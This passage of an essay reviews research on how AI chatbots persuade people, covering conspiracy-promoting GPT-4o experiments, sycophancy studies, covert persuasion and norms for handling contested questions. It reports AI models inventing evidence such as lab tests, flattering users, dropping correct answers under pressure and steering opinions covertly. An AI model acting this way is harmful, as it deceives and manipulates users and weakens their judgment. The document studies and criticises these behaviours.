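Comfort gets him to accept 30 more sound arguments whether it makes him a better judge or just less critical, so an experiment that used only sound arguments could not distinguish the two. He also accepts 2 more unsound arguments if he has become a better judge, and 30 more if he has become less critical. In the second case, he does no better than if he had picked the additional arguments by tossing a coin.

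Comfort can do harm even if the man's ability to judge arguments stays the same. Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing such choices, separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. If comfort only makes the man readier to say yes, until he accepts half the sound arguments, then on the theory's usual assumptions he will also accept about a third of the unsound ones. The sound share of what he accepts falls from 67% to 60%. To raise that share, comfort has to improve his judgment, perhaps by freeing attention he had been using to defend himself.

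To find out which case is closer to the truth, researchers would have to give people sound and unsound arguments in both comfortable and uncomfortable conversations. Existing experiments mostly cover only part of this.

### When the AI argues for a falsehood

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, tested what happens when an AI argues for a conspiracy theory instead of against it. They asked 2,724 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and kept only those whose confidence in it was between 25 and 75 out of 100. GPT-4o then argued for the theory with half of them and against it with the other half. The researchers ran the experiment three times with different versions of the model, and used another AI system to check the accuracy of its claims.

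| Version of GPT-4o | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against | Accuracy of its claims, for and against (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.7 | 12.1 | 70 and 79 |
| Standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 77 and 89 |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | 4.8 | 11.2 | 90 and 91 |

With the first two versions, people moved about as far towards a conspiracy theory as away from one. That looks more like people listening less critically than judging arguments better. One participant started out 49% sure that the government sprays chemicals from planes to control behaviour. The AI described classified documents and said that independent laboratory tests had found metals in the air, and the participant ended up 99% sure.

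A person persuaded by an argument that cites invented laboratory tests has not necessarily reasoned badly. The tests would be relevant if they existed, and nobody can discover that they were invented by thinking harder about the argument. Telling good arguments from bad therefore depends partly on checking facts outside the conversation, and a person who feels at ease may see less need to check.

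People also preferred the AI that misled them. They rated it as less adversarial than the one that argued against the theory, scored its arguments higher (4.11 against 3.84 out of 5) and said it gave them more new information. Their trust in AI also rose more. Costello and colleagues suggest this is because people had chosen theories they found partly credible, so the misleading AI affirmed their judgment while the other challenged it. If so, how comfortable a conversation feels is a poor guide to its accuracy. The man might have felt most at ease with a chatbot that told him he had been right about the vaccine.

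Some results suggest that truth has an advantage. Belief shifted by 40 points or more in 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory, but in 8% of those who heard the case for it. Afterwards, the researchers told the misled participants that the AI might have lied, and a second AI conversation corrected the false claims. In the first experiment, belief then dropped by 17.7 points, to below its starting level. Learning that they might have been deceived is a more likely reason for the drop than the second AI's kind tone, although the researchers had instructed it to acknowledge people's experience "without judgment".

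The experiment shows that an AI can move people in either direction when they have no strong reason to resist it. It can't show that comfort made people easier to mislead, because it did not compare a comfortable conversation with an uncomfortable one. The participants were also undecided and had little to take back.

The same worry applies to politics. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher and colleagues had people form opinions on unfamiliar political topics while talking to a model with a liberal bias, a conservative bias or neither. They did not tell participants about the bias. According to a summary in *Feeling Right vs. Being Right* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), people exposed to a biased model adopted opinions that contradicted their earlier beliefs. If people move towards whichever side the model takes, its bias is partly determining their opinions,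 whether or not those opinions are correct.

Warnings meant to protect people from bad arguments can also make them resist good ones. In the experiment by DiGiuseppe and Robison, warnings about political bias made people less willing to accept what most economists believe, although the researchers had told ChatGPT not to fabricate evidence or deceive anyone. ChatGPT never argued for the mistaken view, so we don't know whether the warnings would have made people resist bad arguments more than good ones.

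### More persuasive, less accurate

A company that only wants its model to be convincing may make it less truthful without intending to deceive anyone. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues, then checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Most of the claims were accurate, but the most persuasive models and instructions tended to produce the least accurate ones.

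The researchers tried eight sets of instructions. Models were most persuasive when told to concentrate on facts and evidence, 27% more so than when told only to be as persuasive as they could. Instructions based on deep canvassing did worse than the instruction only to be persuasive. These results fit the finding in *Just the Facts* that information matters more than warmth. But when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

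They also estimated what would happen if someone combined everything that made a model more persuasive. Such a model would make about 22 checkable claims in a conversation, more than anyone could look up during a conversation of ordinary length, and 30% of them would be inaccurate. The average model in the study made between five and six, with 16% inaccurate. A person talking to the more persuasive model would hear roughly three times as many true claims and seven times as many false ones.

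The false claims seem to have been a by-product rather than the reason these models were persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, its claims became slightly less accurate but it did not persuade people significantly more. They also did not find that additional false claims made a model more persuasive once they accounted for the total number of claims. It is reassuring that a company gains nothing from adding lies, but the results also suggest that people are not good at spotting false claims. If they were, models that made more of them should have been less persuasive, yet the less accurate models were often more persuasive. The later contest with champion debaters supported the same conclusion.

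The study shows that people heard more falsehoods from the more persuasive models, but not that they ended up with worse opinions on policy, since someone can hold a reasonable opinion for bad reasons.

### After the conversation

An AI might teach people to tell good arguments from bad. If a chatbot shows the man why one rumour about a vaccine is false, he may be better able to judge the next one he sees on his parents' forum.

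Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, tested this over four weeks with 67 people in the US and UK. In each of three sessions, participants judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake, discussed them with GPT-4o and judged them again. They then judged new items alone. GPT-4o argued for the correct answer, acknowledging each person's reasoning before presenting evidence.

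Talking to the AI raised people's accuracy by about 21 percentage points on the items they discussed with it. When people started with the wrong answer, they changed it 81% of the time. But their unaided accuracy on the new items that followed was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Nearly all of the decline came from failing to spot fakes. Accuracy at the start of each session, before people used the AI, did not change significantly.

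This suggests that people were temporarily less careful after relying on the AI, not that they permanently lost a skill. Even that is uncertain, because the study had no comparison group that did the same task without an AI. People may have been tired by the end of a 40-minute session, or the fakes in later sessions may have been harder. The evidence is stronger that a month of successful corrections did not make people noticeably better at judging news for themselves.

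Participants also had good reason to defer to the AI, because before the study the researchers had removed the news items it got wrong. Some participants thought they had learned a method. One said in the first session that the AI had taught him nothing, but by the last he believed it had taught him to compare several credible sources. But another participant said the AI had done the checking and left her "fairly passive".

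The AI's approach in a conversation may affect how well people later spot fakes by themselves. They did somewhat better after conversations in which the AI had asked guiding questions (a correlation of 0.29), although those questions did not help while the AI was present. Rani and colleagues looked at 21 strategies the AI used, so one or two correlations of this size could easily arise by chance. Still, a question such as "Who else has reported this?" gives the man something he can use on the next rumour, whereas a correct answer helps him only with the current one.

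### When sparing feelings becomes sparing the belief

A chatbot can avoid embarrassing people by never telling them they are wrong. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to agree with users, flatter them and avoid challenging them. Sycophancy is a failure of non-judgment, since a chatbot can disagree with people without judging them.

Suppose the man writes that the side effects are being hidden and that he isn't stupid for saying so. One chatbot could reply that plenty of sensible people want to know about side effects, then tell him which ones the trials reported and how often. Another could reply that he has obviously done his research and should trust his instincts. Both replies avoid embarrassing him, but the second leaves his belief unchallenged and gives him no evidence about side effects.

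Ryu and colleagues use Goffman's terms to define sycophancy as excessive face-saving, and distinguish two forms. An AI can praise people's choices, which protects their wish for approval. It can also avoid challenging them and tell them that any choice is valid, which protects their wish to be left free to decide. The researchers tested both forms on 31 people in Korea, who discussed moral dilemmas such as whether to report a friend's confession to a crime. A third, neutral version of the AI raised advantages and disadvantages of each option.

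| Style of the AI | Average rise in confidence (0–100) | Freedom from dogmatism afterwards (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Praised the person's choice | 9.0 | 4.09 |
| Withheld any challenge | 8.4 | 4.29 |
| Raised both sides | 4.7 | 5.18 |

Hardly anyone changed their choice with any version of the AI, so the sycophantic one mostly made people surer of what they already thought. Some participants found the neutral version uncomfortable at first, but said answering its questions made their position more precise. The dilemmas have no correct answers, so greater confidence was not necessarily a mistake. The sample was small, and people may have reported more open-minded thinking partly because the neutral AI gave them more to think about.

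Most participants found the AI that withheld challenges insincere, as if it had abandoned them, even though it could pass for the most respectful of the three. Others took its silence as approval, so an AI that says nothing about a belief may still leave the impression that it agrees.

People often like being agreed with, even when it distorts their judgment. In the experiments that Tappin discusses, people who talked to a flattering AI about a real quarrel became surer that they were right. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng and colleagues report that a single conversation had this effect, and that people still trusted and preferred the flattering model. According to Stanford University (2026), the models often endorsed users' actions even when they were harmful or illegal. Cheng and colleagues point out that companies have an incentive to keep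 the flattery because it brings people back.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, studied the same problem by making a model less sycophantic than usual. They gave GPT-5.4-mini one of three sets of instructions, or none, and ran standard tests on each version. In one test, a simulated user kept pressing the model to accept a wrong answer. Then 200 people discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of the four versions.

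| Version | Correct answers after pressure | Discussions in which the person became less confident | Discussions in which the person's opinion changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to put accuracy before agreement ("objective") | 82% | 14% | 36% |
| No special instructions | 60% | 4% | 38% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 45% | 7% | 36% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 9% | 10% | 39% |

All four versions did about equally well on general-knowledge questions when nobody pressed them, so the sycophantic ones were abandoning answers the model could get right. The ordinary version was already fairly sycophantic and changed its answers under pressure far more often than the objective one.

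People lost confidence in their views more often when they talked with the objective version than with the ordinary one. The objective version may have led some of them to notice weaknesses in their views. But average confidence rose by similar amounts in all four groups. The strongly sycophantic version also lowered confidence more often than the ordinary one did, which is hard to explain if only honest disagreement lowers confidence. The questions were also matters of opinion, so losing confidence was not always an improvement.

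The ratings were clearer. Participants gave the objective version 3.66 out of 5 for respect and the strongly sycophantic one 4.47, although the researchers had told the objective version to be respectful. Participants also found the objective version less satisfying than any of the others, and trusted it less than the ordinary version. Naveed and Fain can't tell whether people disliked the disagreement itself or how the model expressed it.

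If people feel disrespected by any disagreement, a chatbot cannot tell the man he is wrong without some loss of face, however well it chooses its words. If the wording is what makes them feel disrespected, the chatbot can be both honest and kind. Hruschka and Appel's experiments at least partly support the second possibility, since people were much more willing to talk again to the chatbot that acknowledged their points than to the firm one.

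### Whether the manner is to blame

A defender of gentle chatbots can reply that all these failures lie in what the chatbots said, not in how kindly they said it. Inventing laboratory tests is no better when the chatbot is rude, and a kind chatbot that tells the truth misleads nobody. On this view, companies should make their models accurate without making them less kind.

The conspiracy experiments support this reply. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, but did not make it any less pleasant. The instruction reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories by more than half and made little difference to how well it argued against them. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it failed to, often because the accurate facts it presented led it to argue against the theory.

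In the invented example, the effect of comfort depends on the source. Suppose 95% of the arguments the man hears are sound, and comfort makes him less critical, so that he accepts 50% of the sound ones and 40% of the unsound ones. The sound share of what he accepts falls only from 97% to 96%, and he accepts two and a half times as many truths as he would if he felt judged, so the comfort is well worth having. But if only 20% of the arguments are sound, the share falls from 33% to 24%, and he accepts four times as many falsehoods. He benefits from being less critical if the source is honest, but he may not know whether it is when he opens the chat window.

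Checking facts does not fully solve this, because a model can mislead people with true statements. GPT-4o still raised belief in conspiracy theories by 4.8 points when it had to be accurate. Costello and colleagues think it did so by stressing suggestive facts and leaving out their context, which is called paltering. A chatbot could truthfully tell the man that drug companies have hidden side effects before and that some people fell ill after the injection, without mentioning that just as many fell ill after a placebo. His best protection is to ask what has been left out, but he may be less likely to ask if, as Tomaino and Jung found, people argue back less with an AI.

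It is also hard to change a model's manner without changing its content. Ryu and colleagues cite research by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), which found that training models to be warm and empathetic made them less reliable, particularly when users expressed emotion. If that holds for the chatbots people use today, the gentlest models may be the least accurate with the upset or embarrassed people their manner is meant to help. A company that makes its chatbot kinder therefore has to retest its accuracy, including with users who sound as worried as the man does.

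## How an assistant should act on contested questions

A company can test whether its chatbot is accurate about a vaccine because there are right answers to check against. There is no agreed answer to whether abortion should be legal, but people can be just as embarrassed to change their minds about it. The makers of an assistant that spares people embarrassment therefore have to decide which beliefs it may try to change, as well as how it should talk. Counsellors who use motivational interviewing decide case by case whether to steer a client towards one outcome or favour neither, which is called equipoise. An assistant could do the same, depending on the kind of question a person asks.

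### Settled facts, disputed facts and values

Whether the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism is a settled question of fact. Studies in several countries have found no higher rate of autism among vaccinated children than among unvaccinated children. The researchers had different funders, and any of them could have built a reputation by finding a link. An assistant may try to change someone's mind on a question like this. It should use evidence, including evidence of the vaccine's real side effects, rather than draw out only the person's own remarks in favour of vaccination, as a motivational interviewing (MI) counsellor would.

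An honest persuader loses little by sticking to accurate evidence, as the conspiracy experiments showed. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) expands that research to a total of 3,996 participants and adds two encouraging results. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote a conspiracy theory. Participants also wrote mock social media posts, which improved a great deal after they heard the case against a theory but changed little after they heard the case for it. So accurate persuasion may also help people who never spoke to the AI.

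Whether the death penalty deters murder is a question of fact, but researchers have argued about it for decades because murder rates change for many other reasons. Here an assistant may aim to make people as confident as the evidence justifies. Suppose, for illustration, that the evidence justifies 40% confidence that the death penalty deters murder. One person is 90% sure that it does, and another thinks there is only a 5% chance. A fair account of the evidence should lower the first person's confidence and raise the second's. If both become less inclined to believe in deterrence, the assistant is probably taking a side. Developers could run this test without knowing the exact figure, as long as they are sure that both people are overconfident.

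Whether abortion should be legal is a question of values. People can agree on every medical fact and still disagree about what a fetus is owed, or what the state may require of a pregnant woman. An assistant can present the best arguments on each side and point out when two of a person's own views conflict, but it should stay neutral on the conclusion. Some moral questions, such as whether slavery is wrong, are no longer open, and an assistant has no reason to be neutral about them.

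Many real questions mix settled facts, disputed facts and values. When the man decides whether to have his daughter vaccinated, how often the vaccine causes a particular side effect may be settled, how long its protection lasts may be disputed, and how much he should weigh other people's children against his own worries is partly a matter of values. An assistant can be firm about the side effect, give a range for the protection and leave the weighing to him. It would withhold facts he needs if it treated the whole decision as a matter of values, and present its makers' values as science if it treated everything as settled.

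### Where the comparison with counselling breaks down

Someone who walks into an addiction clinic expects the staff to want him to stop using drugs, but people who open an assistant to fix a spreadsheet or ask about a rash have not agreed to let anyone try to change their opinions. Even someone who asks about side effects is asking for information, not for help to change.

Counsellors also have different biases, which may favour or disfavour religious clients, for example, so across a country these partly cancel out. A popular assistant has one developer, and any slant in it tilts its answers to millions of people the same way. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), a research agenda for giving people a choice of chatbot personas, warns that small nudges, such as a selective choice of facts, can add up to a significant influence without users noticing.

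An assistant also has no career to lose. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models compares Claude to a professional and gives it a professional's discretion. The Integrity Institute's *Claude’s AI Constitution Series* objects that professionals earn that discretion by being accountable, while Claude has "no license to revoke, no liability to attach". The point about liability is less convincing, because people can sue Anthropic. Still, no professional body can bar a model from practice for steering its clients badly.

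An assistant may also be more persuasive than the counsellor, just as AI was more persuasive than professional fundraisers in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. That supports letting it steer people when the aim is plainly good and being cautious in all other cases.

Because of these differences, an assistant should follow a stricter rule than a counsellor. The waitress test, which is whether a taxpayer would be content for a counsellor not to steer, gives no single answer here, because an assistant's users include people on both sides of the abortion debate. Except in emergencies, such as when someone threatens to kill himself, an assistant should steer people only on questions of fact, and only as far as the evidence supports.

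### What developers require

OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that a model should be objective by default unless a user or a company building on it explicitly tells it otherwise. OpenAI requires explicit instructions because truthfulness and objectivity "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". A debating student can therefore ask for one side of the argument, but the model should not become one-sided just because the student sounds conservative.

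OpenAI also promises never to deliberately compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT, through system messages, which are the instructions a company gives its model before a conversation starts. It says it intends to optimise replies for the user's benefit, not for revenue or time spent on the site.

Earlier versions were more specific about steering. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* said that models should help people make their own best decisions and avoid "steering users with an agenda". According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*, the rules also covered selective emphasis and omission, so a reply about taxation, for example, should give arguments for and against. Companies that built on OpenAI's models could give them a specialised role, but could not have them pose as neutral while pushing an agenda. The wellness app that hid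 its fee for each vaccination would probably have broken that rule, even though European law might not have prohibited this.

The Model Spec also asks for a non-judgmental manner. In one of its examples, a user wants help with a business plan for a tobacco company. In the good reply, the assistant mentions the heavy regulation and helps with the plan, while in the bad one it begins by asking the user to justify the business ethically. The good reply spares the user a lecture without saying that smoking is harmless.

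Anthropic relies more on character. *Claude's constitution*, the final authority on how the company wants Claude to behave, describes the model in terms usually reserved for people, such as "virtue" and "wisdom". OpenAI argues for written rules on the grounds that people cannot debate where the boundaries should lie if the only instruction is to be helpful and safe. A model with good judgment might cope better with a question that no rule was written for, such as one that is half medical and half religious, but an outsider would find it harder to show that its behavior broke a promise.

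The AI company's own interests create another difficulty. The University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* raises the question of how Claude's expected loyalty to Anthropic would affect its answers to a researcher investigating Anthropic, or to someone comparing Claude with its competitors. A user cannot easily tell whether a polite, balanced answer also favors the company.

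Both companies admit that their models may fall short. OpenAI describes the Model Spec as a target, usually up to about three months ahead of how its models behave, and has published tests of how closely they follow it. Anthropic promises to report where Claude departs from what the company intended. Whether an assistant relies on a rule or on good character, someone must still decide which questions are open, and OpenAI concedes that intelligence alone cannot settle trade-offs between values.

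### What people find acceptable

Companies might also ask the people they hope to persuade. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 1,800 people in each of the United States and the United Kingdom in February and March 2026. Each person named a political or social issue that mattered to them, then read about a campaign that disagreed with them on it and wanted to get in touch. The researchers randomly varied whether the campaign wanted to inform or persuade, and whether the person would talk to a human or an AI chatbot.

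The table gives the average difference each change made on scales from 1 to 7.

| Rating of the outreach | Persuading instead of informing (US / UK) | AI instead of human (US / UK) |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | −0.50 / −0.57 | −0.58 / −0.55 |
| Threatens my freedom to decide | +0.87 / +0.79 | +0.19 / +0.27 |
| Has a positive impact | −0.30 / −0.31 | −0.44 / −0.31 |
| Makes me want to avoid future campaigns | +0.42 / +0.56 | +0.38 / +0.50 |
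| Makes me think worse of the organisation | +0.38 / +0.40 | +0.55 / +0.48 |
| I would take part | −0.18 (not significant) / −0.23 | +0.02 / −0.03 (neither significant) |

People objected to persuasion and to the use of AI about equally, but apparently for different reasons. Persuasion mainly made them feel that someone was trying to take a decision away from them. The use of AI contributed less to that feeling and more to the view that campaigns should not operate this way.

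People rated the source lower for being an AI and lower for trying to persuade. An AI that tried to persuade was penalized no more than the sum of these two penalties, although the researchers had expected it to be. In the UK, the combined penalty was smaller than the sum on several ratings. Even so, adding the two penalties for acceptability puts a persuasive AI about 1.1 points below a human who offered information, which is a large gap on a 7-point scale.

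In the UK, the more people usually avoided political conversations, the more favourably they viewed having one with an AI compared with a human. Each extra point of avoidance, on a 7-point scale, shifted the comparison by 0.15 points in the AI's favour. The American result was in the same direction but was not significant. This is only weak evidence that some people want to be spared embarrassment, because people avoid politics for many reasons, including boredom.

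The people surveyed were judging a campaign they had not invited, and they only imagined the conversation. Someone who opens an assistant to ask about a vaccine might mind less. People can also disapprove of something fair or accept something unfair, so a survey can't show whether a practice is legitimate. But it suggests that disclosing an aim to persuade can put people off, and a company may be tempted to keep quiet about that aim.

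### Dangerous and wrong are different complaints

A company may not gain much by keeping quiet about its chatbot's attempts to persuade. Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, describes an eight-week field experiment with 3,160 people. Some participants had a chatbot that argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, without telling them it was doing so. Others had an ordinary chatbot, and a third group had the ordinary chatbot and then one openly persuasive conversation.

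| What participants had | Average change in attitude (standard deviations) | Equivalent change on a yes-or-no question about the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The open conversation had more than ten times the effect of eight weeks of covert argument. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because they assign people to persuasive conversations that a chatbot cannot force on anyone in ordinary life. Simon thinks that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once you have it. Assistants have an advantage in getting attention, since people already use them every day for other things. Kalla's covert chatbot had that advantage too but had little effect, perhaps because people rarely discuss economic policy while getting help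 with an email.

The result is reassuring about covert persuasion on one kind of subject, but a small effect could still matter at scale. If an assistant with 10 million users shifted the views of 1% of them, it would affect 100,000 people. It is uncertain whether covert argument would shift that many. If the three groups were of similar size, each had only about a thousand people, and chance alone could easily produce a difference of 0.034 standard deviations. We also can't infer much from the experiment about someone who asks his assistant about the same vaccine every night.

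The covert chatbot is still unacceptable. A company that secretly had its assistant argue politics with customers would be abusing their trust even if none of them changed their minds, because they would have had no chance to discount what they read or to choose another product.

The open conversation was far more powerful than the covert kind of persuasion. It is also much easier to defend, because a person who knows a chatbot is trying to persuade him can answer back or stop reading. Open persuasion can still be dangerous if its claims are false, so regulators worried about harm have reason to watch it closely, especially its accuracy. Anyone who cares about honesty also has reason to forbid covert persuasion, even if it barely works.

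### Five practices

An assistant should tell the person, before the conversation gets going, whether it is trying to change his mind and who wants it to. *Just the Facts* found that disclosure made no detectable difference. Its data were about 6.5 times as likely if disclosure had no effect as if it had one, though the estimate still allowed for a loss of up to about 6 points.

Exposing manipulative tactics has a different effect. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that flagged these tactics while people talked to an AI with a hidden objective. People moved 15.3 points out of 100 towards the belief the AI was promoting when there were no flags, and 3.3 points when there were. The flags may have made people distrust everything the AI wrote, including its sound arguments. Still, we would expect this difference if evidence persuades people even when they know its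 purpose, while manipulation works only if they don't notice it. An honest company therefore has little to lose by disclosing its aim.

According to Tomaino, people argue less with an AI because they see little point in trying to persuade it. An assistant should therefore ask what the person finds unconvincing, and change its answer if they raise a good objection. It shouldn't change its answer if they only repeat themselves more angrily, because that would be sycophancy.

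**An assistant should be equally kind whether or not the user agrees with it.** If it becomes warmer each time a user concedes a point, it is rewarding them for agreeing, and if it turns cool when they resist, it is punishing them. Developers could check for this by comparing its replies to two invented users, one who concedes and one who doesn't, and asking people which user it seems to like better.

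**An assistant should never use a confession as leverage.** People tell assistants things they would not tell their families. If the man admits that he has had doubts for months, the assistant should not later write, "You've said yourself that you don't really believe this." That would pressure him to stay consistent with what he admitted, when a private conversation was supposed to remove that pressure. The same applies to anything the assistant remembers from earlier conversations.

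**An assistant should let people leave undecided.** Someone who can end the conversation only by agreeing may say he agrees when he doesn't. The assistant should stop when he wants to, without making a last appeal or sending an unrequested reminder the next morning. It can mention a real deadline, such as the last day of a vaccination clinic, because he may need to know it.

### Two invented conversations

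A man tells an assistant that he has called a vaccine dangerous for years and talked his cousin out of an appointment to get it. He is no longer sure and asks whether he was wrong. In this example, the vaccine's safety is well established. The assistant replies, "I think the evidence on safety is against what you told people, and I'll try to show you why. I'd like to know if any of it doesn't convince you, because I could have something wrong." It then tells him what the trials found, including the side effects, and where to look up the figures.

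He objects that the maker once hid problems with another drug. The assistant answers that this is a good reason not to rely on the company's word, and shows him side-effect records that health agencies keep themselves. He reads them and writes that his cousin is unprotected because of him. The assistant offers to help him work out what to say to his cousin, if he wants, and otherwise leaves the subject alone. An app that earned a fee for each booking might instead tell him that he could start putting this right by booking today. When he says he still doesn't know what to think, the assistant replies, "You don't have to decide tonight. A nurse could go through the trial results with you if you'd like to hear it from someone else."

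The assistant told him plainly that he had been wrong, so it could not spare him all embarrassment, but it avoided adding more. He could test the evidence before he had to say anything to his family.

In the second conversation, a student who has always opposed legal abortion writes that she has begun to doubt her view and feels like a traitor to her church. She adds that abortion causes breast cancer anyway. The assistant first explains that large studies that recorded abortions before any cancer appeared have found no link, but that this doesn't tell her whether abortion should be legal. "I'm not going to try to move you either way on that," it continues. "What made you start to wonder?"

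She describes a friend who ended a pregnancy after becoming seriously ill. The assistant asks what her friend's experience changed for her, and then which parts of her old view still seem right. She thinks the law should have allowed her friend's abortion, but she still believes that a fetus has a right to life. The assistant explains that some people reconcile those beliefs by allowing abortion only when the woman's health is at risk. Others believe that no one should have to sustain another life with her own body, and still others believe that even a serious illness does not justify ending an innocent life. When she asks what the assistant thinks, it replies, "A lot of people ask me that, and I don't want to push all of them in one direction. I can give you the strongest case for any of these." She says she'll think about it, and the assistant doesn't press her further.

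The assistant stayed neutral about the law but was as firm about cancer as it had been with the man about the vaccine. It did not congratulate her on her doubts or warn her about losing her church. A developer could test its neutrality by comparing these replies with the ones it gives a student who has always supported legal abortion and now has doubts. A woman deciding about her own pregnancy would need a different conversation, with medical information, time limits and where to get help.

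### Three objections

If nearly all the evidence on a question of fact favours one answer, giving each side equal space can mislead readers by making the question look open. An assistant should instead give each view as much space as its evidence deserves, and should describe a minority view on a factual question about the death penalty as a minority view. Equal space is fairer on questions of values, but someone still has to choose which views to include. A selection of views on abortion that seems balanced in Texas may seem odd in Sweden, where far fewer people want to restrict it. Developers can't find a selection that everyone would call balanced, but they can explain how they choose and let people complain.

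There is some evidence that an assistant cannot be neutral on contested questions. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) tested spoken conversations with an AI about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough, measuring opinions on an 11-point scale. Compared with a control group, people moved 0.96 points towards "not far enough" when the AI argued for that view, and 0.38 points towards "too far" when it argued for that instead. When the AI was not supposed to steer them, they still moved 0.37 points towards "not far enough".

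The model may have had a slant that its instructions did not remove. Or people may have moved that way because they were thinking the subject through, which would not be a fault in the AI. The undirected conversation moved people less than half as far as open argument in the same direction. A developer that can't eliminate a slant can still measure it, reduce it and publish what remains. Letting people choose between differently designed assistants might also help, but *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* notes that researchers have hardly studied this, and people might choose the one that agrees with them.

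**Silence leaves people mistaken.** An assistant that follows these practices volunteers facts, as it did when it told the student about cancer, but it holds back on values. If abortion is a grave wrong, or if banning it is, then a neutral assistant will leave millions of people mistaken about something important when it might have persuaded some of them.

But the assistant's developer could be the one who is mistaken. When a friend gives the student bad moral advice, her other friends can argue with it. If one company gave the same bad advice to everyone who asked, fewer people would be left to notice the mistake. People who want to change the student's mind, such as her priest, her friend or a campaigner at the door, can still tell her openly what they believe. This answer is weaker for someone with nobody else to talk to. An assistant could offer to argue each side in turn as strongly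 as it can, so that she at least hears the arguments that might have changed her mind.
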